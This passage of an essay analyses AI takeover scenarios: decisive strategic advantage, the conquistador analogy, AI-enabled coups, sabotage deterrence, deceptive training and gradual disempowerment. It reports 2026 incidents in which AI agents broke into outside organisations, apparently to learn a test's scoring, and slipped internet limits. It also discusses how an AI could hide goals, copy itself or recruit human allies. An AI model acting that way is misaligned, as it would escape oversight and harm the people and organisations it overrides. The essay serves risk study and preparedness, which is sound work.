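| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all ten | Value of winning needed to justify the attack |
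|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 190 |
| 95% | 60% | 69 |
| 99% | 90% | 12 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 2 |

An attacker that can sink 19 submarines out of 20 still has a 40 per cent chance of suffering full retaliation. It has to be almost perfect, and it can't rehearse the attack to check. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines and mobile launchers or build a leak-proof missile defence. He argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.

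The table assumes that an attacker hunts each of the ten submarines separately. If all ten depended on the same communications software, one hidden flaw could disable them together, and the attacker would need to succeed only once. Exploiting such a flaw looks like the most plausible way for a lead in AI to undermine nuclear deterrence, because AI systems are already good at finding software flaws.

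*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that the race to general AI has no equivalent of nuclear retaliation, because a leader with an obedient general system would dominate the follower in every domain. But step 4 still has to establish that the leader would gain such dominance. After the leader's system passes its final tests, the follower's nuclear-armed submarines would remain a threat until the leader had designed, built and deployed something that could deal with them.

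Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state is supreme in everything short of nuclear war. Subnuclear dominance doesn't require a perfect first strike and would still transform world politics. But it wouldn't create a singleton, because Bostrom's definition requires an agency that can prevent threats to its own existence.

### The conquistadors

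An AI system that started in one laboratory would control a tiny share of the world's resources. A common objection to takeover scenarios is that such a system would therefore need godlike technology to become stronger than everyone else combined. In the 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo offered three counterexamples. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, took many of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire. Francisco Pizarro did the same to the Incas in the 1530s with fewer than 200.

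Their weapons were better than their opponents', but by less than people tend to imagine. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many of the Spaniards in Mexico gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror can defeat one rival at a time, recruiting allies from the losers and onlookers for the next battle. Cortés's army was about 98 per cent native, so his 500 Spaniards would have been part of a force of roughly 25,000. As long as the army gains more strength from each victory than it loses in the fighting, it keeps growing. How far it gets may then depend more on how much there is to conquer than on the size of its original advantage.

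Critics replied that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquest succeeded. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his heir, which set off a civil war. By one estimate, it killed 60 to 90 per cent of the population within a few years. One critic argued that a society that has lost nine tenths of its people has practically stopped existing, because nobody knows who is in command.

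Kokotajlo answered that even a tenth of the Incas would have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. He also pointed out that Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor and allied himself with the city-state of Tlaxcala before smallpox broke out among the Aztecs, and that disease did not help Albuquerque. The Black Death killed an enormous share of Europe's population, yet small bands of foreigners did not take over its kingdoms. These replies are good in Cortés's case but weaker in Pizarro's, since he arrived in the aftermath of the Inca civil war. Albuquerque is also a weaker example, because he mostly took ports rather than whole societies.

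Local allies are a bigger problem for the analogy, because the conquest of Mexico was partly a civil war that outsiders joined and came to lead. The Tlaxcalans were old enemies of the Aztecs, and they and the Spaniards used each other. Afterwards the conquerors left many local rulers in place and collected tribute through them, and the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933.

This makes an AI takeover easier to imagine in one respect. A system with no army or robots could gain power by offering generals, companies or governments an advantage over their rivals. But the Tlaxcalans knew almost nothing about Spain, whereas people who received such an offer today would know stories about machines that turn on their makers. Under smooth expansion, they would also have good AI advisers of their own.

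Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors won because of their technology, but that it wasn't enough by itself. The Spanish and Portuguese also had experience dealing with unfamiliar peoples, while the Aztecs and Incas had little. No AI system has any practice at taking over a world, though a very intelligent one might not need it. He also acknowledged that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. His cases show that a small force can sometimes conquer a large society, but they don't show how often one would succeed.

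None of these conquests led to control of the whole world. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk estimated that large empires before modern times rarely ruled many more than about 60 million people. The Mongols ruled about 110 million, but their empire broke up in a war of succession within a generation. Empires usually collapsed because rulers lost touch with distant provinces or heirs fought each other. An AI system could run every province at once and would need no heir, so it could avoid both problems unless its copies developed different aims as they learned from different experiences. Garfinkel told Elliot that values and institutions might naturally be more stable in a world that depended heavily on AI, especially if one political community dominated it. The fourth requirement could therefore be easier for an AI system to meet than it was for any earlier conqueror.

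### Enough power for a catastrophe

Kaj Sotala's 2018 chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* proposed a lower standard than decisive strategic advantage, called major strategic advantage. A system meets it if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, on the scale of ten million deaths or more, even if the system could not rule anyone.

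The two standards are far apart because destroying things is easier than governing them. North Korea could kill millions of people with nuclear weapons, but it can't set South Korea's taxes. Similarly, a system that could design and release a dangerous virus might kill a large share of humanity and still be unable to govern the survivors.

Several systems could meet Sotala's standard at once. If five systems could each cause a catastrophe, the danger would be roughly five times as great as with one, but none of the five would be a singleton, because each would have to fear the others. Someone convinced that no system will ever gain a decisive advantage therefore still has reason to worry about catastrophes. Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe also doesn't show that one system could take control of the world. A system might use the threat of a catastrophe to extort concessions and build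 up its power, but it would then have to survive everyone's efforts to disarm it.

### Taking over a state, or outgrowing the others

If a company or a rogue system can take over the US or Chinese government, it doesn't have to defeat either country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined this route in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a would-be dictator no longer needs their cooperation.

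The report identifies several ways this could happen. A head of state could insist on military AI that obeys him personally instead of the law. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government then buys, and if those systems help design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people at a leading company could keep the best system to themselves and use it to plan a coup, write propaganda and break into military networks.

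A coup needs a much smaller lead than world conquest, because the plotters have to outmatch only the institutions that would stop them, and they can start inside those institutions. The plotters would then face the choice that the American government faced in 1945 with its nuclear monopoly, whether to use a lead against other countries. A group that has just overthrown its own constitution is less likely to hold back abroad. But it would control only one country, and other countries would still have their own armies and AI.

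In another Forethought study of 2025, Davidson asked whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anybody. A country that produces a quarter of world output keeps that share if every economy grows at the same rate, however fast. But if its output doubles every year while everyone else's doubles every two years, it reaches half of world output in just over three years and 99 per cent in just over 16.

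His case depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger, which AI could cause by turning extra output directly into extra workers. A bigger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one, and its share would keep rising. But the rest of the world's economy starts out three times as large as this country's. If the other countries traded freely and shared their technology, they would together be the bigger economy and would grow faster. The leader therefore has to keep its methods secret for years or rely on the others staying divided.

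Outgrowing the world is hard to deter because it involves no attack and offers no obvious moment to retaliate. But it is slow enough for everyone to see, so rivals could copy the leader's methods, withhold minerals and machinery, or threaten war before their share became negligible. The leader might also suffer setbacks. RAND argues that in plausible intermediate scenarios, even modest advantages in resilience and risk management could help countries or companies that lose the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later.

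### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before a technical lead turns into dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that seeks dominance through AI can expect other states to sabotage its project, so it has little reason to try. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of disabling the weapon before anyone can use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares possible regimes for controlling AI, suggests that such threats may be the default. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and corrupted models and escalate to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

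AI development is currently easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. In his view, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such dangers come from racing to superintelligence in general, whatever the deterrence policy. They add that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a determined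 rival, which would have to spend part of its resources protecting itself.

Mazarr also rejects the idea of a single decisive leap. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, with no moment at which one side could impose absolute hegemony. If he is right, step 4 is doubtful and MAIM deters something that was already unlikely. But small steps can add up to a large lead if one side takes them faster, and he agrees that his country shouldn't fall far behind.

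Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can detect a bid for dominance before it succeeds. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials for that reason. A state may lose its independence by missing a real bid for dominance, or start a war by mistaking a new cloud computing service for one.

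False alarms would probably be common. Suppose that one AI project in a hundred is close to giving its owner dominance, and that an intelligence agency flags 90 per cent of such projects and 5 per cent of the rest. For every 100 projects, the agency would raise an average of 0.9 true alarms and about five false ones, so roughly 85 per cent of its alarms would be wrong. A government that knew this would hesitate to attack on the basis of a single alarm.

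The run-up might also be short. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks fully automated AI research could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are of months to years. Even months could leave little time. In the fastest case of the earlier example on self-improving software, six doublings took 76 days. If an agency needed two months to recognise what was happening, its government would have about two weeks left to decide and act.

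In Byrnes's version of the brain in a box, a small team would use about ten chips, leaving rivals nothing to see or bomb. In Elliot's smoother version, rivals could find and attack the leading system much more easily, because it would run in enormous data centres after years of visible progress. Deterrence would still be difficult, because rivals couldn't tell from gradual progress when ordinary competition had become a bid for dominance, and an attack at any particular moment would look like an overreaction to one more improvement. Sabotage therefore seems most likely to work against a project that is large and clearly speeding up, but still months away from success.

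It is also designed for states. A threat to destroy a company's data centres may restrain the company but would do little to restrain an AI system that had secretly copied itself elsewhere. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer to make AI infrastructure resilient enough to withstand a rival's temporary advantage. This would reduce the first mover's reward, and nobody would have to judge when to attack.

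### Several general systems at once

If nobody gets far ahead, several general systems will exist at the same time, probably with different owners. Garfinkel didn't regard spreading power among many systems as a major protection against misalignment in itself, since most of them would still have to be safe. If most were badly misaligned, he thought, their keeping each other in check would do little to help people. He compared this situation to that of gorillas caught between warring human communities.

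The comparison with gorillas fits a world in which machines no longer need people, since warring human groups gain nothing from an alliance with gorillas. At first, though, people would own the power stations and factories and hold the legal right to use them, so a system in conflict with another would have good reason to seek their help. It might warn them of its rival's plans or help them shut the rival down. People would then be more like the Tlaxcalans, who had something to offer and some choice of allies, and who did better than the Aztecs but still ended up under Spanish rule.

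A balance would also be fragile if one system grew faster. Elliot suggested that a system willing to gather power would have a huge advantage over systems whose makers had forbidden them to. Garfinkel made a similar point about the spread of farming. There is some evidence that people often preferred hunting and gathering, but groups that farmed gained an edge, and with no central authority, the others had to copy them or lose influence. Competition among AI systems could reward expansion in the same way, even if most owners preferred to keep their systems within limits. This wouldn't necessarily leave one winner, because the other systems could expand too, or combine against the fastest-growing one.

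Well-matched systems have a reason to bargain because fighting destroys resources. Suppose a war between two equally strong systems for control of the world would destroy 30 per cent of the world's resources. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 70 per cent, so each expects 35 per cent on average. Both would do better under any agreement that gave each more than that. People would get a share only if they could make a war more damaging to the systems or if one of the systems cared about them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for dividing up Africa, and no African ruler took part.

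Such an agreement lasts only if both sides can trust it. A system that expects to be weaker next year has a reason to fight now, before its rival can demand a bigger share. States have often faced this problem, and Rendall and colleagues note that analysts since Thucydides have counted shifts in power among the causes of war. They also mention that general AI might make binding commitments easier. Two systems might inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor that pursued a mixture of their goals and hand over their resources to it. That successor would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though neither of its builders had ever been far ahead of the other.

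## What a smooth transition changes about preparedness

If AI broadens gradually, people will have lived with weaker systems for years before any system could take control of the world. Garfinkel told Elliot that the two main benefits are that people notice the risks from smaller mishaps and can learn by trial and error how to make AI safe. He gave much less weight to power being spread across many systems, since most of them would still have to be safe.

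Suppose 20 general systems each have a 2 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is dangerous is then 33 per cent. If only one is, it would face 19 safe rivals, so it would probably do less harm than a brain in a box with the same fault. But developers copy one another's training methods, so all 20 systems could have the same flaw, and then there would be no safe rivals to oppose them.

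### Time to see it coming

Garfinkel argued in his interview with Lempel and colleagues that a smooth transition is less likely to catch people off guard. One reason is that planners can extrapolate from earlier progress, which they couldn't do in a brain-in-a-box scenario. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, and AI can handle 16 hours of skilled work today, then in 13 months it will be able to handle a working month (about 160 hours). A government that needs a year to write rules for AI that runs month-long projects would know to start now.

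A smooth trend helps people prepare only if they extrapolate from it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The broadest measures of AI ability had been rising fairly steadily, so a sudden jump doesn't explain the underestimate.

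Gradual change can also lull people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls this the "boiling the frog" problem. If each advance is modest, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something serious is happening. The paper suggests agreeing in advance on a trigger point that would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Measuring that share would require data that AI companies mostly hold. The trigger would also achieve little unless governments had decided beforehand how to respond.

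Smooth expansion gives people time to build institutions only if it is also slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. In their example, the Cuban missile crisis at ten times the historical pace would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate, wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. Treaties, elections and the training of officials don't speed up just because research does. For the people in charge, the faster pace would be like living through a century of normal change while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI could progress from useful assistants to superintelligence in eight months without a single jump, and most parliaments would not have finished debating the first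 month's events by then.

### Faults that appear while they are small

In Garfinkel's account, a system's goals develop along with its abilities, so its developers can notice a bad goal before the system can do much harm. His example is a house-cleaning robot that cares only about minimising dust. Its developers would notice their mistake long before the simulated robot learned to take over the world, and probably before it learned to use a door knob.

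He also expected the difficulty of alignment to delay some products. If programmers tried to write out by hand everything a city-planning AI should value, they would obviously fail, so sensible people wouldn't deploy one until it could learn what residents want. The risk of an accident could therefore stay low even if alignment is very hard. But this delay only protects against faults that customers notice, because a system that does its job well while hiding a bad goal would sell as well as a safe one.

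Elliot suggested that a system might seem aligned throughout its training, and that people would discover otherwise only when it had become extremely powerful. Garfinkel answered that two things would have to go wrong for this to happen. Training methods that seemed promising would have to produce systems willing to kill everyone, and people would have to miss every serious problem with those methods until such a system existed. He doubted both. If a method tended to make systems deceptive, he expected some of them to try deception before they were good at it, and to fail.

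A smooth transition gives developers more chances to discover a problem. Suppose a training method makes systems deceptive, and developers have a 30 per cent chance of detecting the deception in each generation of systems. In a brain-in-a-box scenario, where only one training run matters, they get only one such chance. Over ten generations, they have a 97 per cent chance of detecting it at least once. Garfinkel expected countless training runs, for systems of intermediate ability in many different fields, over several years.

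However, later generations would presumably be better at deception. If the chance of exposure starts at 30 per cent and halves with each generation, the chance that at least one of the ten is exposed is only 49 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the first three generations. People would therefore have to take the early, clumsy cases seriously, because there might be no later ones.

Developers would also have to correct the underlying fault. If they catch a system lying, they can retrain it until they no longer catch it, but this may have taught it to lie only where nobody checks, which can look the same in tests as honesty. Trial and error is much more reliable for a fault such as bad arithmetic, which a system has no reason to hide.

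Elliot also argued that the last situation would be unlike all the earlier ones, because no training environment can reproduce the position of the most powerful agent on Earth, with resources and strategies that no earlier system had. An accountant's 20 years of honesty while auditors check every payment is poor evidence of how he would behave as an absolute ruler. Garfinkel's point about failed deception doesn't fully answer this, because the system might have had nothing to hide if it formed no plan to seize power until doing so became possible. Smooth expansion lets people hand over authority in small steps and observe the results of each, but the step after which they can no longer take it back remains untested.

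Garfinkel put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, which he thought was low for someone working on the problem. He acknowledged that his confidence in early warnings was closely tied to his expectation of continuous progress. That confidence also depends on the warnings coming from the right kind of system. If Byrnes is right about a new kind of AI, experience with language models may not carry over to it.

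### Help from intermediate systems

AI that is capable but not yet dangerous could help people prepare for its successors, for example by looking for faults in other models, repairing software or advising governments. A brain-in-a-box scenario leaves no time for this, because the first system able to help is also the first that could do serious harm.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people can safely leave to later, better AI. They think there is little point in spending heavily on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. But some problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. If a small group uses AI of intermediate ability to seize a government, the superintelligence that comes later will belong to that group, so nobody else can ask it to restore the constitution. Other solutions take years, however good the AI's advice is. For example, whoever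 is chief executive or president when an intelligence explosion starts may still be making the decisions when it ends.

Governments may also be slow to use the AI help available to them. In 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend changing purchasing and security rules early and training staff before they need to rely on AI advice in a crisis.

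Help from intermediate AI is most dependable when people can check it. Engineers can test an AI's software repair by running the program and trying to break it. They have no comparable test for an AI's argument that another system's goals are safe, and the AI making the argument may have the same flaw as the system it is judging. Intermediate AI also speeds up the research that makes AI more powerful. If it makes safety research three times as fast and research on new abilities four times as fast, safety research falls further behind, even though safety researchers achieve more each month than before.

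### Whether people act on warnings

In the study of AI risk, a "warning shot" is a mishap bad enough to cause alarm but small enough to survive. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, doubted that governments would respond sensibly to one. In early 2021, he had advised people to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. COVID-19 had killed tens of millions and cost trillions of dollars, yet campaigners had got nowhere near a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought such a ban should have been far easier to achieve than control of AI. Governments pay for many of the laboratories, and few people have much to lose if the research stops. In AI, enormous commercial interests favour continuing, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

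Readers of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* replied that the pandemic was only one example. One listed the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, the repair of computers before the year 2000, the Nunn-Lugar programme to secure the former Soviet Union's weapons, and asteroid tracking. Most of these efforts began before any disaster. This reader thought that governments act more readily when the harm is sudden, when it threatens the decision-makers themselves and when a response is already available. Another reader, who had spent the pandemic in Britain, concluded that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying.

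A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any on the list, and quoted Yudkowsky's contrast with nuclear weapons, which don't produce more and more gold up to an unpredictable point where they ignite the atmosphere. AI might do something like that, since each more powerful system would earn more money until one caused a disaster. This is a good reason to doubt that governments would stop AI for long. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would make companies report accidents or lock up dangerous models, because companies could still make money from AI under those rules.

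Even a dramatic event may not change the minds of people who aren't ready for it. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* says its author recognised ChatGPT as a warning at once, after years of working out what such a system would imply. The same post claims that earlier warnings had little effect because even experts disagreed about what was happening. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that warnings now look more likely than early writers on AI risk assumed, but that almost nobody is planning what to do after one. An accident dominates the news for only a few weeks, and a government can use that time if it has a draft law ready. Otherwise it may have nothing to vote on until public attention has moved elsewhere.

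### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from at least two companies took unauthorised action against outside organisations. On 11–13 July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, apparently to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

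These incidents fit Garfinkel's expectation that faults would first appear in survivable forms, but they also showed how badly a company can lose track of its own systems. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and more capable agents could do much more in that time.

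Companies responded within weeks:

- On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.
- On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that it also held back its largest planned run until 28 August.
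- On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a halt to its outside security evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training.
- On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.
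- By 25 September, after an agent had got round limits on its internet access, OpenAI had said that it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported that training would resume only once the company was confident in its additional safeguards. Soon afterwards came the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

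The August pauses were brief. If ability doubles every four months, two weeks without progress leaves a developer's AI about 8 per cent less capable than it would have been. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the attack. The September pause was a stronger response because it had no end date and covered more of the company's work.

Governments did less. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord, described in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The European Union had binding rules, but they were written before these incidents. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission could begin enforcing the duties of makers of general-purpose models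 on 2 August 2026. On 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, an amendment took effect that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Soares's prediction was more accurate about governments than about companies. One commenter, explaining Soares's views, had said he placed more hope in corporations, and another had suggested that leading laboratories might slow down after a warning even if policy stayed the same. Both comments fit the events of August and September. But three months is a short time to judge governments, since legislation usually takes years.

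It is also too early to say whether developers have learned to correct the fault. The UK AI Security Institute gave models a simulated task in which they could attack targets unrelated to their instructions. As The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a pre-release version of Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If trial and error were working, the rate should have fallen. But OpenAI's protective filters were off during the test, and some of the rise may reflect greater skill, since a more capable model will succeed at more of the attacks it attempts.

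### Short leads and the pressure to continue

Competition can reduce the time to prepare that smooth expansion provides. In February 2026, months before these incidents became public, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic still paused some of its work that summer, but the policy made a long pause depend on how close its competitors were.

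When progress is smooth and methods spread quickly, leads are short, which makes a singleton less likely but also makes it harder for the leading developer to slow down. A developer with a seven-week lead can't stop for six months without falling far behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a strong lead could slow down during the most dangerous period, and might even persuade its rivals to accept that lead by promising to share power and wealth afterwards. The same lead would also make it possible for the country to break that promise.

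Without such an arrangement, developers cut their safety checks to keep up with the least careful one, even if they would all prefer to be careful together. In a later podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel returned to the spread of farming and doubted that foresight could have stopped it, because even if every community had agreed not to farm for 5,000 years, somebody would eventually have started planting. States that chose not to industrialise in the nineteenth century made themselves easier to colonise.

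Garfinkel thought the risk of losing control of AI might be an exception, because the catastrophe would be sudden and what people did about it could make a permanent difference. He has a point, because an owner gains nothing from a system that acts against its owner, whereas competing hunter-gatherers had no similar reason to avoid farming. But the exception applies only if developers agree on how large the danger is. A developer that thinks its system is 99 per cent safe may continue when another, looking at the same evidence, would stop.

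### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI could also gradually take control away from people, even if no system ever seeks power. They think economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't work without human labour. A government funded by taxes on wages needs healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative citizens, but if it were funded by taxes on AI profits, it would have much less reason to care whether they are represented.

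Most people might feel better off in the early stages. About 60 per cent of American output now goes to labour. If output grew tenfold while labour's share fell to 10 per cent, total wages would still rise by two thirds, but people's smaller share of income would give them much less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, even in a country that looks rich.

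Each change makes the others harder to resist. Voters might use the state to protect human jobs, but companies would spend some of their growing AI profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. Young people would stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, giving employers even more reason to use AI. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

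This kind of disempowerment requires none of Elliot's four steps, and smooth expansion makes it easier to miss because no single change looks like an accident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until one event triggers a catastrophe. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come downstream, from managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs. Testing individual models before release would not achieve either.

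Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts describe feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out resistance that would slow it down. He points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could likewise produce mass movements and serious conflict before AI has replaced most workers. Jedlička calls such a break in society a "social singularity."

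His criticism is a reason to think a quiet slide into powerlessness is less likely, though it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. It also casts doubt on an assumption behind the case for smooth expansion, that gradual technological change allows gradual adjustment. AI could improve by the same amount every month while politics changed abruptly, and a government facing riots or a general strike might be unable to use the extra years well.

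### Preparing for a sudden or a gradual arrival

Anyone who expects a brain in a box has to finish the important work before it appears. The method for making the system safe must work on the first attempt, the developer's security must already be good enough to stop theft or escape, and officials need powers they can use within days. If smooth expansion is more likely, people can improve their methods as they go, but they need time to adapt and ways to learn from experience, such as tests that track new abilities and rules that require companies to report incidents.

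Toner (2025) explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* where that time could come from. Her concern is that criminals and terrorists might use AI to attack power grids or design diseases. The first system with a dangerous ability is usually very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. She calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, and can improve the security of power companies, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and build better systems for detecting outbreaks.

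The length of the buffer depends on how the ability spreads. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in a little over four years. But people don't need to train a model if an open-weight one already has the ability, and the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier. Toner favours keeping the most capable models private for a while to lengthen the buffer, and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that the buffer starts sooner. She opposes trying to restrict access permanently, which she compares to controlling uranium if bombs needed less of it each year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

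Her argument is about misuse, and she is much less confident that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that are out of control. Societies have long experience with criminals using new weapons but none with machines more capable than people. She also expects the approach to work less well if several dangers arrive within a few years. For a brain in a box, the buffer might not exist, since the first system with a dangerous ability could use it immediately.

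| Task | If general AI arrives suddenly | If AI broadens gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Must work the first time | Developers can correct them over many systems |
| Monitoring | Looks for small or secret projects | Follows trends and watches for agreed triggers |
| Incident reports | May come too late | Provide evidence for new rules |
| Public defences | Must be in place beforehand | Can expand during each adaptation buffer |
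| Jobs and public income | Little time for reform | Need protection over many years |

Effort should depend on how much preparation would help in each scenario, as well as on how likely the scenario is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that general AI arrives suddenly and a 90 per cent chance that the transition is gradual. A programme that cuts the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points in the sudden case would reduce the overall risk by 2 points, while one that cuts it by 2 points in the gradual case would reduce the overall risk by 1.8 points. A small chance of a brain in a box can therefore justify a good deal of preparation, provided that the preparation would work.

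The burdens of preparation also matter, because only very intrusive surveillance could find a small team working with ten chips. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* describes what controlling nuclear weapons has required, including an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. A cheap AI algorithm would have no such physical bottleneck, so similar measures could greatly restrict people's freedom and still fail.

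Several measures would help in either case. Better security at AI companies would make it harder for a thief to steal a dangerous system or for the system to copy itself elsewhere. Resilient power grids, hospitals and banks would limit the damage from any attack, whether by people or AI. Governments also need to know what companies are doing with unreleased models. As a Lawfare article on American AI policy notes, rules that apply only when a company releases a model don't address the risks from its use inside the company. Outside evaluators working within companies could help, but only if they can see the most capable systems and report their findings to someone with the power to act.

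Agreements about sharing power are also useful in both cases, and they are easier to make before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources after superintelligence to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. Once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has that reason to share. Similarly, within a country, almost everyone can support safeguards against a takeover by one person or company until it becomes clear who could carry one out.

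Some measures could help if the transition is smooth but do harm if it is abrupt, or the reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that faster progress in algorithms now might spread an intelligence explosion over a longer period, because less room for improvement would remain when AI took over the research. If AI broadens smoothly, that could give people more time with useful but manageable systems. If general ability appears abruptly once somebody finds the right method, faster research would only make that happen sooner. A pause would give people time to finish their safeguards, but it would build up a hardware overhang if factories kept making chips. It would therefore be safer if it also limited the accumulation of chips.
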